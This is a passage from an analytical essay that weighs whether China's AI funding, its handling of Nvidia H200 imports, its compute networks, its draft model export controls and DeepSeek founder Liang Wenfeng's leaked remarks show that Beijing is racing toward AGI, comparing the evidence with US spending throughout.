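The national AI fund is the programme closest in name to what a believer in AGI would want, but its payments so far are small. The fund has 60.06 billion yuan to invest over 13 years, according to AsianFin's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (2025). That averages 4.6 billion yuan a year, roughly one-thousandth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

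In October 2026 an industry ministry official, Wei Wei, said the fund had backed a number of high-quality projects. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) found three disclosed direct investments. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling AI, which makes a video-generating model, and joined a funding round for Moonshot. After nearly two years, the total is about 2.4 billion yuan, or 4% of the fund, excluding Moonshot, for which Caixin gave no amount. The fund may have invested more through other funds or in unannounced deals.

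DeepSeek did not depend on this money. The Information reported in June 2026 that the company had raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first funding round, so the national fund supplied about 2% of it. The deal valued DeepSeek at 350 billion yuan, so the fund holds about 0.3% of the company. An investment of that size gives the government a connection to the company but pays for very little compute.

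Even so, the fund's managers apparently wanted a stake in frontier AI. The ministry set the fund up to "invest early" and "invest small", and Xi urged financiers to do the same in July 2026, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Backing frontier models requires the opposite, since the companies that train them are already large and need billions. Yet all three of the fund's disclosed deals were with prominent model developers, and the round it joined at Moonshot valued that company at $35 billion. But a manager who wanted a safe and popular investment might have picked the same companies.

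The data-centre network is a much bigger promise, and accounts differ on who will pay for it. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that agencies were drafting a plan in June 2026 to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years, mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) replied that the number dated from January 2025, when officials projected that new guidelines on data infrastructure would drive about 2 trillion yuan of total investment. That total could include private as well as public money. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) expects computing networks to depend mainly on corporate investment.

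These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In Bloomberg's version, state-owned telecoms companies such as China Mobile would run most of the data centres, and a state-owned company's spending can be counted as either corporate or public money. The plan would be a large new effort if the central government borrowed 2 trillion yuan to build data centres, but not if it counted what telecoms companies would have spent anyway. Bloomberg's sources said the talks were at an early stage.

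Including upgrades to the power grid would raise the same plan's total to at least 5 trillion yuan. The plan is part of an infrastructure programme called the Six Networks, which a Chinese brokerage expects to cost more than 26 trillion yuan. Most of that programme has little to do with AI, including flood defences, irrigation and 770,000 kilometres of urban pipes.

Money that the state has already committed to data centres is better evidence than a draft. Reuters reported in November 2025, from a review of government tenders, that AI data-centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. That averages more than $20 billion a year, far more than the national AI fund could spend. But a tender shows only that a public body agreed to pay for something, and the result may be of little use. Wang writes that many data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30%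 of capacity since the boom of 2023, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

### What the companies build

Chinese technology companies are now spending much faster than they promised. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, or about 32 billion a quarter. Its capital expenditure in the quarter to June 2026 was 67.7 billion. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026) adds that Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan in that quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and Baidu spent 11.4 billion. Together the three spent about 132 billion yuan ($19.5 billion), double the 64.7 billion that Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) gives for the previous quarter.

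ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a private company and discloses less. It planned 160 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) of capital expenditure for 2026, up from 150 billion in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Stocktwits' *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*.

These figures can be properly compared because both sides are companies paying for their own buildings and equipment. The credit-rating agency Moody's, as reported by Caixin Global, expects China's leading technology companies to raise their capital expenditure from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion in 2026. It expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion. Moody's calls that roughly six times as much, though its own figures give 4.8 to 5.6 times. The investment firm Capital Group, which Lee cites, estimates $118 billion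 for China and $791 billion for the United States, or 6.7 times as much.

The companies' accounts favour the lower Chinese estimate. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu kept spending at their June rate for the rest of the year, and ByteDance kept to its plan, the four would spend about 620 billion yuan ($92 billion) in 2026. Moody's may count more companies, but spending would probably also have to keep accelerating to reach its forecast. Radar Digital's newer *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) puts Chinese AI investment for 2026 at $139 billion, up 103%. That implies about $68 billion for 2025, which is close enough to Moody's figure for the technology companies that the two counts probably cover much of the same spending.

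In August 2025 Bank of America's analysts thought AI capital expenditure across China might reach 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) that year, according to The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. That is $33 billion more than Moody's count for the leading technology companies. State telecoms companies, local governments and smaller firms could account for the difference, which is of the same order as the state funding that Reuters found in tenders. But Bank of America's figure was a forecast, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much the state adds.

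The next table shows how much the American lead depends on what is compared. Shares of output are calculated using round figures of $32 trillion for the American economy in 2026 and $21 trillion for the Chinese economy.

| What the comparison covers | China | United States | American figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China programme against four companies' plans | $28 billion | $650 billion | 23 |
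| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 23 |
| Venture capital for AI companies, 2025 | $13.9 billion | $194 billion | 14 |
| Big technology companies' building, 2026 (Capital Group) | $118 billion | $791 billion | 6.7 |
| Big technology companies' building, 2026 (Moody's) | $140–165 billion | $785 billion | 4.8–5.6 |
| The Moody's figures as a share of national output | 0.7–0.8% | 2.5% | 3.1–3.7 |
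| The Moody's figures plus China's whole data-centre plan | $199–224 billion | $785 billion | 3.5–3.9 |

The last row favours China because it assumes that Beijing adopts the data-centre plan, spends a fifth of the planned budget every year, and pays for data centres that nobody would otherwise have built. It also leaves out American government spending.

The two multiples of 23 match by coincidence, so neither supports the other. The second comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, and covers private investment in AI companies. It leaves out guidance funds and what Alibaba spends from its own profits, so Stanford HAI warns that it probably understates China's investment in AI. In the same data, private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and video, was $163.6 billion in the United States and $1.5 billion in China, a multiple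 of 110. The OECD found a multiple of 14 using a different dataset and a narrower kind of investment.

Fundraising also changes quickly, and the 23 to 1 ratio describes 2025. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) gives a similar picture and puts the city's share at over 30% of the national total. DeepSeek's single round in June was worth more than half of what Stanford HAI counted for all of China in 2025.

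### Dollars, output and gigawatts

Spending as a share of national output shows how much effort each economy is making relative to its size. By that measure, the American lead shrinks from about five times to a little over three, because the Chinese economy is smaller. The American share is still very large. Longterm Wiki puts the 2026 capital expenditure of five American companies at about 2.1% of output, which is consistent with the 2.5% given above for six companies. In the first quarter of 2026, AI investment accounted for nearly half of American economic growth but added only a fraction of a percentage point to growth in China, according to Caixin Global's commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026).

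In a race, however, the absolute amount a country spends matters more than how large that amount is relative to its wealth. By Capital Group's figures, the ratio of US to Chinese spending fell from 7.5 in 2025 to 6.7 in 2026, but the gap in dollars grew from $368 billion to $673 billion. It is therefore fair to describe China as either catching up or falling further behind, depending on which measure is used.

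Spending is also hard to compare because land, labour and construction cost less in China, so a dollar builds more there. The International Energy Agency expects American data-centre capacity to grow from 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 100 in 2030, and Chinese capacity from 28 to 67. The United States would add 48 gigawatts, only 1.2 times China's 39, although American companies are outspending Chinese ones about five to one.

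Cheap construction cannot explain a difference that large. Much of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips, but these totals count a gigawatt of ordinary servers the same as a gigawatt of the best AI processors. The spending totals for leading technology companies also leave out other builders, such as the Chinese telecoms companies. Comparing gigawatts therefore overstates China's position if the question is who can train the strongest models, while comparing dollars overstates the US position if American companies pay more for the same thing. Judging how much of the gap is real requires comparing what each country's chips can do.

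### What each government adds

Few people conclude that the United States is staying out of the AI race, because its companies are spending more than a hundred times as much as the federal government. Washington's budget alone would suggest little interest in AI. Stanford HAI counts about $5.9 billion of federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements in 2024, and $20.4 billion since 2013. The biggest sources of AI grants in 2024 were the health department and the National Science Foundation, neither of which is trying to build AGI.

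A small state budget is therefore poor evidence of what a government believes. The better test is how much each government adds to what its private sector would do anyway, and where it puts the money.

The Chinese state puts far more money into AI than the US government does. Stanford HAI relays an estimate that guidance funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, while private investors put in about $119 billion between 2013 and 2024. That is about $1.50 of state money for every private dollar. The corresponding US figure, based on federal grants and contracts and private investment from 2013 to 2024, is about four cents. The comparison is rough, since guidance funds buy shares they hope to sell at a profit, while federal agencies mostly pay for research. The periods also differ, and the Chinese estimate depends on which companies count as AI companies. Stanford SCCEI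 puts AI's share of guidance-fund investment at 23%, which would raise the $184 billion to $210 billion. These differences are far too small to account for the gap between $1.50 and four cents.

State funding has also become harder to avoid as private and foreign investors have withdrawn. Chen reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. These figures cover all industries, not just AI. In the United States, by contrast, nobody had published details of any government stake in a private AI company by July 2026, according to Legis1.

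State money may also draw in private money. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced guidance-fund investments through intermediate funds to the companies that received them. Of the 4,115 AI companies with both government and private investors, 71% had received government money first. Private investors may have taken the state's choice as a sign that a company would get official help. If so, counting only state money understates the state's influence. But the order of investments does not prove that government money attracted private money, because good companies might have found private backers anyway.

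Where the money goes weakens the case that Beijing is preparing for AGI. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds were more spread out across the country than private ones and backed companies with weaker records. Many local funds are required to invest locally, so they help to replace the private investors that poorer provinces lack. The companies that government funds backed grew quickly afterwards, increasing their software output by about 500% by 2023, although from a low starting point. This looks like a sensible way to develop a region, but a government trying to reach AGI first would put most of the money into a few strong laboratories.

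Chips are an exception, but the two governments are more alike there. The third Big Fund is worth about $47 billion, and all three together nearly $100 billion. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductors. Wang cautions against comparing these figures directly, because the American money is a limited package of grants and tax credits, while the Chinese funds buy shares and add to many other subsidies. Washington has recently started buying shares too, including $874 million in seven semiconductor companies. Chip spending is weak evidence about AGI in any case.

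### How much a convinced government would have to add

The Caixin Global commentary makes the best economic argument for a larger Chinese effort. Companies that build AI capture only part of its value, and the rest goes to everyone who uses it, so private investors spend less than would be best for society. In the United States, a stock market boom makes up for this, because shareholders will finance enormous losses in the hope of a breakthrough. China has no such boom, so the commentary concludes that the state and its banks must step in, and that some waste is acceptable.

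For this reason, the same small state budget could mean different things in the two countries. An American president who expected AGI could leave the spending to Microsoft, while a Chinese leader who expected it would see Chinese companies spending a fifth as much as their American rivals and would have to decide whether to make up the difference. The argument doesn't require anyone to expect AGI, since it would apply equally to a very useful technology that improved slowly.

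On Moody's figures, the gap in 2026 is $620 billion to $645 billion, or about 3% of China's national output. Even if the data-centre plan were entirely new public money, its $59 billion a year would fill less than a tenth of that gap. Just to match the American share of output, Beijing would still need to add about $350 billion to $375 billion a year, about six times what the plan would provide. No programme that Beijing has announced or reporters have uncovered is close to this size.

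So the Chinese state is not spending as if coming second in AI would leave China permanently subordinate. This may be because Beijing doesn't believe in AGI, but it could also be planning to copy it cheaply, unable to buy enough chips, or unwilling to borrow so much when local governments are already deep in debt. Money alone also would not bring Chinese AI companies more paying customers. Lee points out that American cloud companies can sell new computing power worldwide, while their Chinese rivals earn most of their revenue at home in a price war.

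Matching the American total may be the wrong standard. Much of that $785 billion goes to serving paying customers, and competing companies duplicate one another's work. The four companies in the Brookings count plan to spend an average of about $160 billion each. China's leading technology companies will together spend roughly that much in 2026, if Moody's is right. If Beijing expected AGI soon, it could therefore try to build a single project on the scale of one American giant's by taking control of what Chinese companies already buy. Those companies would lose customers, and their chips would still be worse than American ones. But taking control would cost the treasury very little and would barely show in a budget.

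## How to check chips, computing power and open models

A state takeover of companies' computing power would barely show in a budget, so observers also have to watch what Beijing does with chips and models. Kyle Chan argued in a February 2026 essay that a government sprinting towards AGI would import every advanced chip on offer, bring the country's computing power under central control and stop companies from giving away their leading models. He saw Beijing doing none of the three then. Since then, Beijing has kept a huge stock of Nvidia chips out of the mainland, begun drafting a plan for state-run data centres and proposed export controls on advanced models.

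These decisions still need interpreting, since a government can refuse chips or restrict models for reasons unrelated to AGI.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

Nvidia's H200 is better for training AI models than any chip China makes, though Nvidia has newer processors. The US government barred its sale to China until 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia sell it to approved customers. By May 2026, American officials had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

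In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American export-control chief, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Washington does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

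In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent each import about 10,000 H200 chips, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Moon (2026) in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips. Most of those must stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

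By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have presumably cleared the American controls, but they still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate had said that China would build clusters of 100,000 GPUs if it had the chips, and the number in Hong Kong is enough for six.

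Chinese companies clearly want H200 chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. A shortage of chips therefore explains much of what the companies do, but Beijing is partly responsible for it.

Several motives could explain the refusal. Chinese leaders may not care much about the frontier. They may want to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, or fear relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off. They may also be holding back purchases as a bargaining tool in trade talks.

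The details of China's chip policy suggest that officials care about frontier models. AsiaOne says The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. Officials who did not care about frontier models would have no reason to reserve the best chips for training them. The policy looks like an attempt to keep Chinese labs competitive while making sure that Huawei has buyers.

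That would make the refusal part of a plan to win a long race. But a leader who thought the next two years would decide the balance of power would probably take all 600,000 chips and worry about Huawei later. Whether Beijing is indifferent or patient, its handling of the H200 suggests that it does not expect AGI to decide that balance soon.

Large orders for weaker chips may help show why Beijing rations Nvidia's H200. Reuters reported in October that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had together ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which would cost more than $35 billion at list price. If Beijing admits these cards in bulk while still rationing the H200, dependence on Nvidia cannot be its only reason for doing so.

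### What Huawei can supply

How much China loses by refusing Nvidia's chips depends on the quality and number of Chinese alternatives. The Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. It says Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

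Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Hudson cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's much newer B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is about 1% to 2% of US production.

By these estimates, Beijing is keeping out about as much computing power as Huawei, its leading chipmaker, can produce in a year, and possibly several times as much. A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic, a common measure for training, as an H200. On that measure, the Hong Kong stock is equivalent to about 240,000 B300s, more than the top estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output. Lower-precision measures favour the B300 more and would narrow the gap between the stock and Huawei's output.

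Huawei is also unlikely to catch up soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it considers very aggressive. Even so, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving and its output is growing. The council and Hudson both use these figures to argue for strict export controls, so they have a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. But the council's assumptions favour Huawei, which makes its result harder to dismiss.

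Refusing the H200 could still be sensible. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforces tough controls, the American total could be 12 times as large in 2027. By 2030 it could be 17 times as large if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. If Washington takes a more commercial approach, the ratio could peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030, depending on Chinese production.

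China's own chip factories therefore matter most if Washington sets the toughest limits on chip sales. A leader who expects to lose access to American chips has good reason to steer customers to Huawei now, even if Chinese models are weaker in the meantime. This strategy helps China around 2030 but does little for it in 2027, when the size of the gap depends mainly on access to American chips.

### Computing power abroad

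Chinese companies can use chips that are kept off the mainland by training models in places like Malaysia or Singapore, on hardware they own or rent there. Until recently, a Chinese government that cared about AGI could therefore have protected Huawei at home while Chinese labs used Nvidia's chips abroad. That would make the H200 decision weaker evidence of Beijing's priorities, although it would not explain why so many chips are sitting unused in Hong Kong.

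In November the US government moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, said the rule would bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

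Beijing's next decision on the Hong Kong stock will therefore be more informative than its earlier ones. If it keeps the chips out after its companies have lost much of their capacity abroad, it must be willing to let those companies fall behind for a while. If it lets the chips in, that could mean it had been relying on foreign data centres all along, or that it fears Washington will withdraw the H200 licences, as in Rhodium's tougher scenario, and wants the chips while it can get them. Neither explanation would require a new belief in AGI.

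### Who controls China's compute

Chan's evidence on central control comes from the national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网络), a government project to link data centres across the country. Its companion programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (东数西算), moves computing from the crowded coast to inland provinces. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, described the network in *Qiushi* as a long-term effort to make better use of fragmented resources. In February, Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent.

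Chips scattered across a national network are less useful than the same number in one place. When thousands of chips train a model together, each works on a small part of the calculation and must exchange results with the others many times a minute. Fast cables can handle this inside one building, but chips in different cities would spend much of their time waiting. A national network can easily send separate, smaller jobs to whichever site has room, but it can't easily make fifty small sites work together as one large one.

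The industry ministry's early AGI projects envisaged data centres with 1,024 GPUs, as ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out, which is small even for a single site. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips for three months would take 1,024 of the same chips about 24 years. However, DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on only 2,048 Nvidia chips. A cluster half that size could support useful research, and perhaps an efficient copy of someone else's advance, but not a race to train the largest models first.

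Wuhan shows how thinly the capacity is spread. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a major industrial and research city with some 2,000 research and high-technology enterprises and several networks of computing centres. The networks were due to reach a combined 30 exaflops (30 quintillion calculations a second) in 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually do, the whole city would have the equivalent of about 30,000 H200s, a twentieth of the stock in Hong Kong.

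Linking such sites has been difficult. *Chasing artificial general intelligence*, by the China-focused consultancy Sinolytics, attributes this to mismatched power supplies, technical fragmentation and inefficient institutions. Software written for one maker's chips often needs rewriting for another's, so even two centres in the same city may not be able to share a job.

Scattered chips are becoming somewhat more useful, though. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Separate sites can generate those attempts without constant contact. The work of running finished models for customers is also easy to spread across sites. Counting only large clusters would therefore understate what China can do.

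The biggest change since February is the draft plan for 2 trillion yuan of data centres. State-owned telecoms companies would run most of them, so if Beijing adopts the plan, the state will control much more compute than it did when Chan wrote. But the plan would add new centres and let the technology companies keep their own. The five-year plan is also cautious and only requires officials to study the case for very large clusters. As of early December 2026, no public report had shown Beijing taking over the companies' data centres.

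Beijing has had one good opportunity to concentrate compute without seizing anything, because it decides which companies may import H200s. The numbers under discussion in July would have been enough for at least one cluster of 100,000 chips. A government organising for a race might have given them all to its strongest lab. Beijing instead let several companies have about 10,000 each, which keeps them all going but puts none of them close to the American leaders.

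An even split of chips among labs doesn't prove that Beijing doubts AGI. Officials may think that competing labs make faster progress than a single national one, and the recent success of Chinese start-ups would support that view. Dividing the chips also avoids a fight with powerful companies. Washington has not pooled its companies' chips either, although some of its officials talk about a race. Still, pooling would do more for China than for the United States, because no Chinese lab can buy enough chips on its own.

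Many Chinese data centres stand partly empty, so a national system for booking spare capacity would make sense for purely commercial reasons. An official announcement might make this look like centralisation, but customers would still choose what to run. An order cancelling other customers' bookings to make room for one lab's training run would be much better evidence of a race.

### Export limits on advanced models

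Most Chinese labs release open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China commission, describes the result as a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

Chan expected a government racing for AGI to end open releases, because publishing a model gives rivals whatever advantage it contains. But this argument is weaker for a country in second place, which has less to give away and can gain more from outside developers' improvements. Free Chinese models also take customers from American companies that need the revenue to build their next models. Releasing models openly is therefore weak evidence that Beijing doubts AGI, at least until Chinese models take the lead.

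In July Beijing seemed to be reconsidering overseas access to its top AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options went as far as barring the public release of the most advanced models.

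Nine days after that report, Xi praised open source in his Shanghai speech. Leaders of Chinese labs at the same conference told Asia Society that the government had not pressured them to close their models. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Matt Sheehan thought the Party was unlikely to give up open models because they bring it too many political advantages. But on 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download.

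Two weeks later the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that gave each side something. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. The Chinese government explained how the rules would apply to models:

- A company that publishes a restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence, with approval coming almost as soon as it files.
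- Technology already in the public domain, through open-source releases or academic papers, would fall outside the controls.
- Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, because the technology itself would stay in China.
- A company that installed a restricted model on computers abroad would need a licence, though it could get one automatically in lower-risk cases, such as on its own overseas cloud.

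An outright ban would apply to narrower categories. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. The ban would also cover AI that writes and alters malicious code. These criteria concern secrets and cyberattacks. A government worried about losing a race to AGI would more naturally have based the ban on general ability or training compute.

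Beijing also proposes to leave access to programming interfaces open, which lets Chinese companies go on selling abroad. Rivals can use these interfaces for distillation, as American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing, so a government determined to protect a lead would want to limit access.

Other parts of the catalogue suggest that Beijing may simply be protecting industries in which Chinese companies have technology worth copying, just as American controls protect chipmaking. The draft also adds 12 solar technologies, including methods for making advanced solar cells, and 5 in biomedicine. Nobody thinks solar cells will give one country permanent control over the others. The promise of easier exports to members of China's new international AI organisation also fits Sheehan's view that sharing technology wins friends.

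Even so, the draft would give Beijing a power it could use later, because companies would have to file for a licence before publishing a restricted model. Officials would then know about planned releases and could stop granting approval automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October, before the rules became final. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

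If a leading lab stops publishing its models, Chan's test requires evidence of an official order, such as a refused licence or a lab withdrawing a model it had promised to release. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* describes labs turning away from open models for business reasons, which aren't evidence of state policy.

### Manus and the researchers who stay home

Beijing has been stricter about companies and people than about published models. At the end of 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Beijing intervened, and the companies had to reverse the deal in 2026.

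The case shows how far Beijing will go to keep AI talent and technology out of American hands, even after a company has left China. It is less clearly about AGI. Manus was known for a product that ran largely on other companies' models, so its sale would not have given Meta a Chinese frontier model. But letting the deal stand would have shown other founders that they could move to Singapore and sell to an American buyer. Even a government that saw AI only as a valuable industry would have good reason to prevent that.

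Reported travel limits are similarly ambiguous. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely. Officials may have feared that researchers would reveal secrets, take jobs abroad or be arrested as leverage in a dispute. Governments also take such precautions with people who work on missiles and chips. If officials suddenly extended the limits to hundreds of junior researchers at a single lab, that would be more unusual and would suggest that the lab was working on something secret.

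### Could Beijing be hiding an AGI project?

All this evidence concerns what Beijing does in public. Chan also considers whether Beijing could be racing in secret, using its hesitation over chips and its support for open models as a distraction. Chan thinks it is not, partly because officials, state-backed institutes and company founders all discuss general AI openly.

That argument has a weakness, because public research and a secret project can coexist. In 1940, it was publicly known that American universities studied nuclear physics. Open institutes could even provide a secret project with staff and a plausible reason to buy equipment. Physical traces are a better test of whether such a project exists.

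A hidden project with 500,000 chips as good as the H200 would be large enough to matter in a race with the American labs. Each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the project would draw about 750 megawatts.

| Trace | What the project would need | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More than Huawei's estimated output for 2026, or a very large supply of smuggled Nvidia chips | Small shipments arrive through intermediaries, in unknown numbers |
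| Electricity | 750 megawatts, probably at a few sites | China's data centres had about 28 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 |
| Staff | Hundreds of skilled researchers and engineers | Prominent founders still run their companies and talk about AGI |
| Construction | Large halls, substations and cooling equipment | China is building many large data centres, often with unclear users |

Chips would be the hardest to hide. If the project took most of Huawei's output, Alibaba, Tencent and other customers would notice their missing orders. Smuggling on the necessary scale would leave a trail through dealers in several countries, and American investigators are looking for one. A hidden buyer would explain the high price of H200 servers, but ordinary demand from companies explains it just as well. It would also be strange for a government that secretly needed 500,000 such chips to leave 600,000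 in storage. The government might avoid them because American licences name the customer, but it could still let companies have them and take the companies' other chips for itself.

Electricity consumption would reveal much less, because the project would use under 3% of China's data-centre capacity, too little to stand out in national figures. China also has more spare power than its rivals. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates it ahead in energy but well behind in semiconductors and cloud computing. Satellite images could show the buildings, substations and heat from the cooling equipment, but it would be hard to tell from them whether a data centre belonging to a state telecoms company was serving bank customers or training a secret model.

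Staff might reveal the project sooner. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A similar silence among China's best-known AI researchers would be a warning. In 2026 they were publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement, and their employers were competing for customers and investors. Some less prominent engineers, however, could disappear from view without anyone abroad noticing.

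In February, Chan reported no trace of a hidden project, and ChinaTalk had found no central AGI project a year earlier. Neither described a systematic search of satellite images, purchasing records and researchers' careers, so their findings are weaker evidence than a thorough search that found nothing would be. The scarcity of chips is the best reason to doubt that a very large project exists, because it limits what Beijing could build even in secret.

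A small one is much easier to imagine, because ten thousand H200s would need about 15 megawatts and could fit into an ordinary data centre. That is several times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and enough for the armed forces or an intelligence agency to adapt strong models for their own purposes. It would be a serious military programme, but a state that thought its future depended on reaching AGI first would build more than this.

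Beijing could also hide a project inside a well-known lab. This would require only secret orders and a larger share of the country's chips, not new buildings or a new team. The lab would probably delay or cancel its open releases, turn away customers to free up computing power, and receive far more imported chips than its rivals.

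## How to separate developers' aims from the government's

Several leading Chinese AI companies want to build AGI, but their founders can have this ambition whatever Xi believes. Talking about AGI also helps them attract researchers and investors. Observers often quote founders to show what China wants, but founders' aims would be better evidence about the state if the state had picked them, paid for most of their work or told them what to build.

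### Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks

In late July 2026, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting in May between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, circulated on the Chinese internet. Momentum Works, which publishes a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated part of it and warned that Liang had not confirmed it. Bloomberg had not verified it either, but its sources said, in a report that Fortune (2026) carried, that DeepSeek had paused a new funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the leak. The transcript's central point also has support from before the leak, when Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI.

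According to the transcript, Liang wants each DeepSeek model to help build the next one, which he called "the fastest route to AGI". He said AI already helped his researchers a great deal but could not yet work alone. The main obstacle was continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Nobody had found a method that really worked, and he thought general intelligence would follow easily once someone did. He also saw no limit yet to what larger language models could achieve.

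This is close to recursive self-improvement as American labs describe it, but Liang's conclusion differed from the usual American one. He thought that AI's help with research might speed up progress, but that AGI would arrive gradually, with "no critical point". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that he expected the United States to stay ahead in capability for now while China pushed down the price of AI, and that the dangers of AGI never came up. If Xi asked Liang for advice, Liang might tell him that AGI is coming and that China does not need to get there first.

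Liang told the investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", which ChinaTalk reads as a promise to manage the company's finances carefully. He also said DeepSeek's biggest disadvantage was in high-quality labelled data, and that closing this gap would take time more than capital. Half the company's core researchers were working on it.

The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek a few weeks later but supplied only about 2% of the round. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own money and Tencent put in 10 billion. In October DeepSeek raised another $15.9 billion, according to a Crunchbase report cited by Sacra. That is nearly twice the size of the whole national AI fund. Liang's own investment is good evidence that he is sincere about AGI, and the rest of the money suggests he can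 pursue it whether or not Beijing agrees with him.

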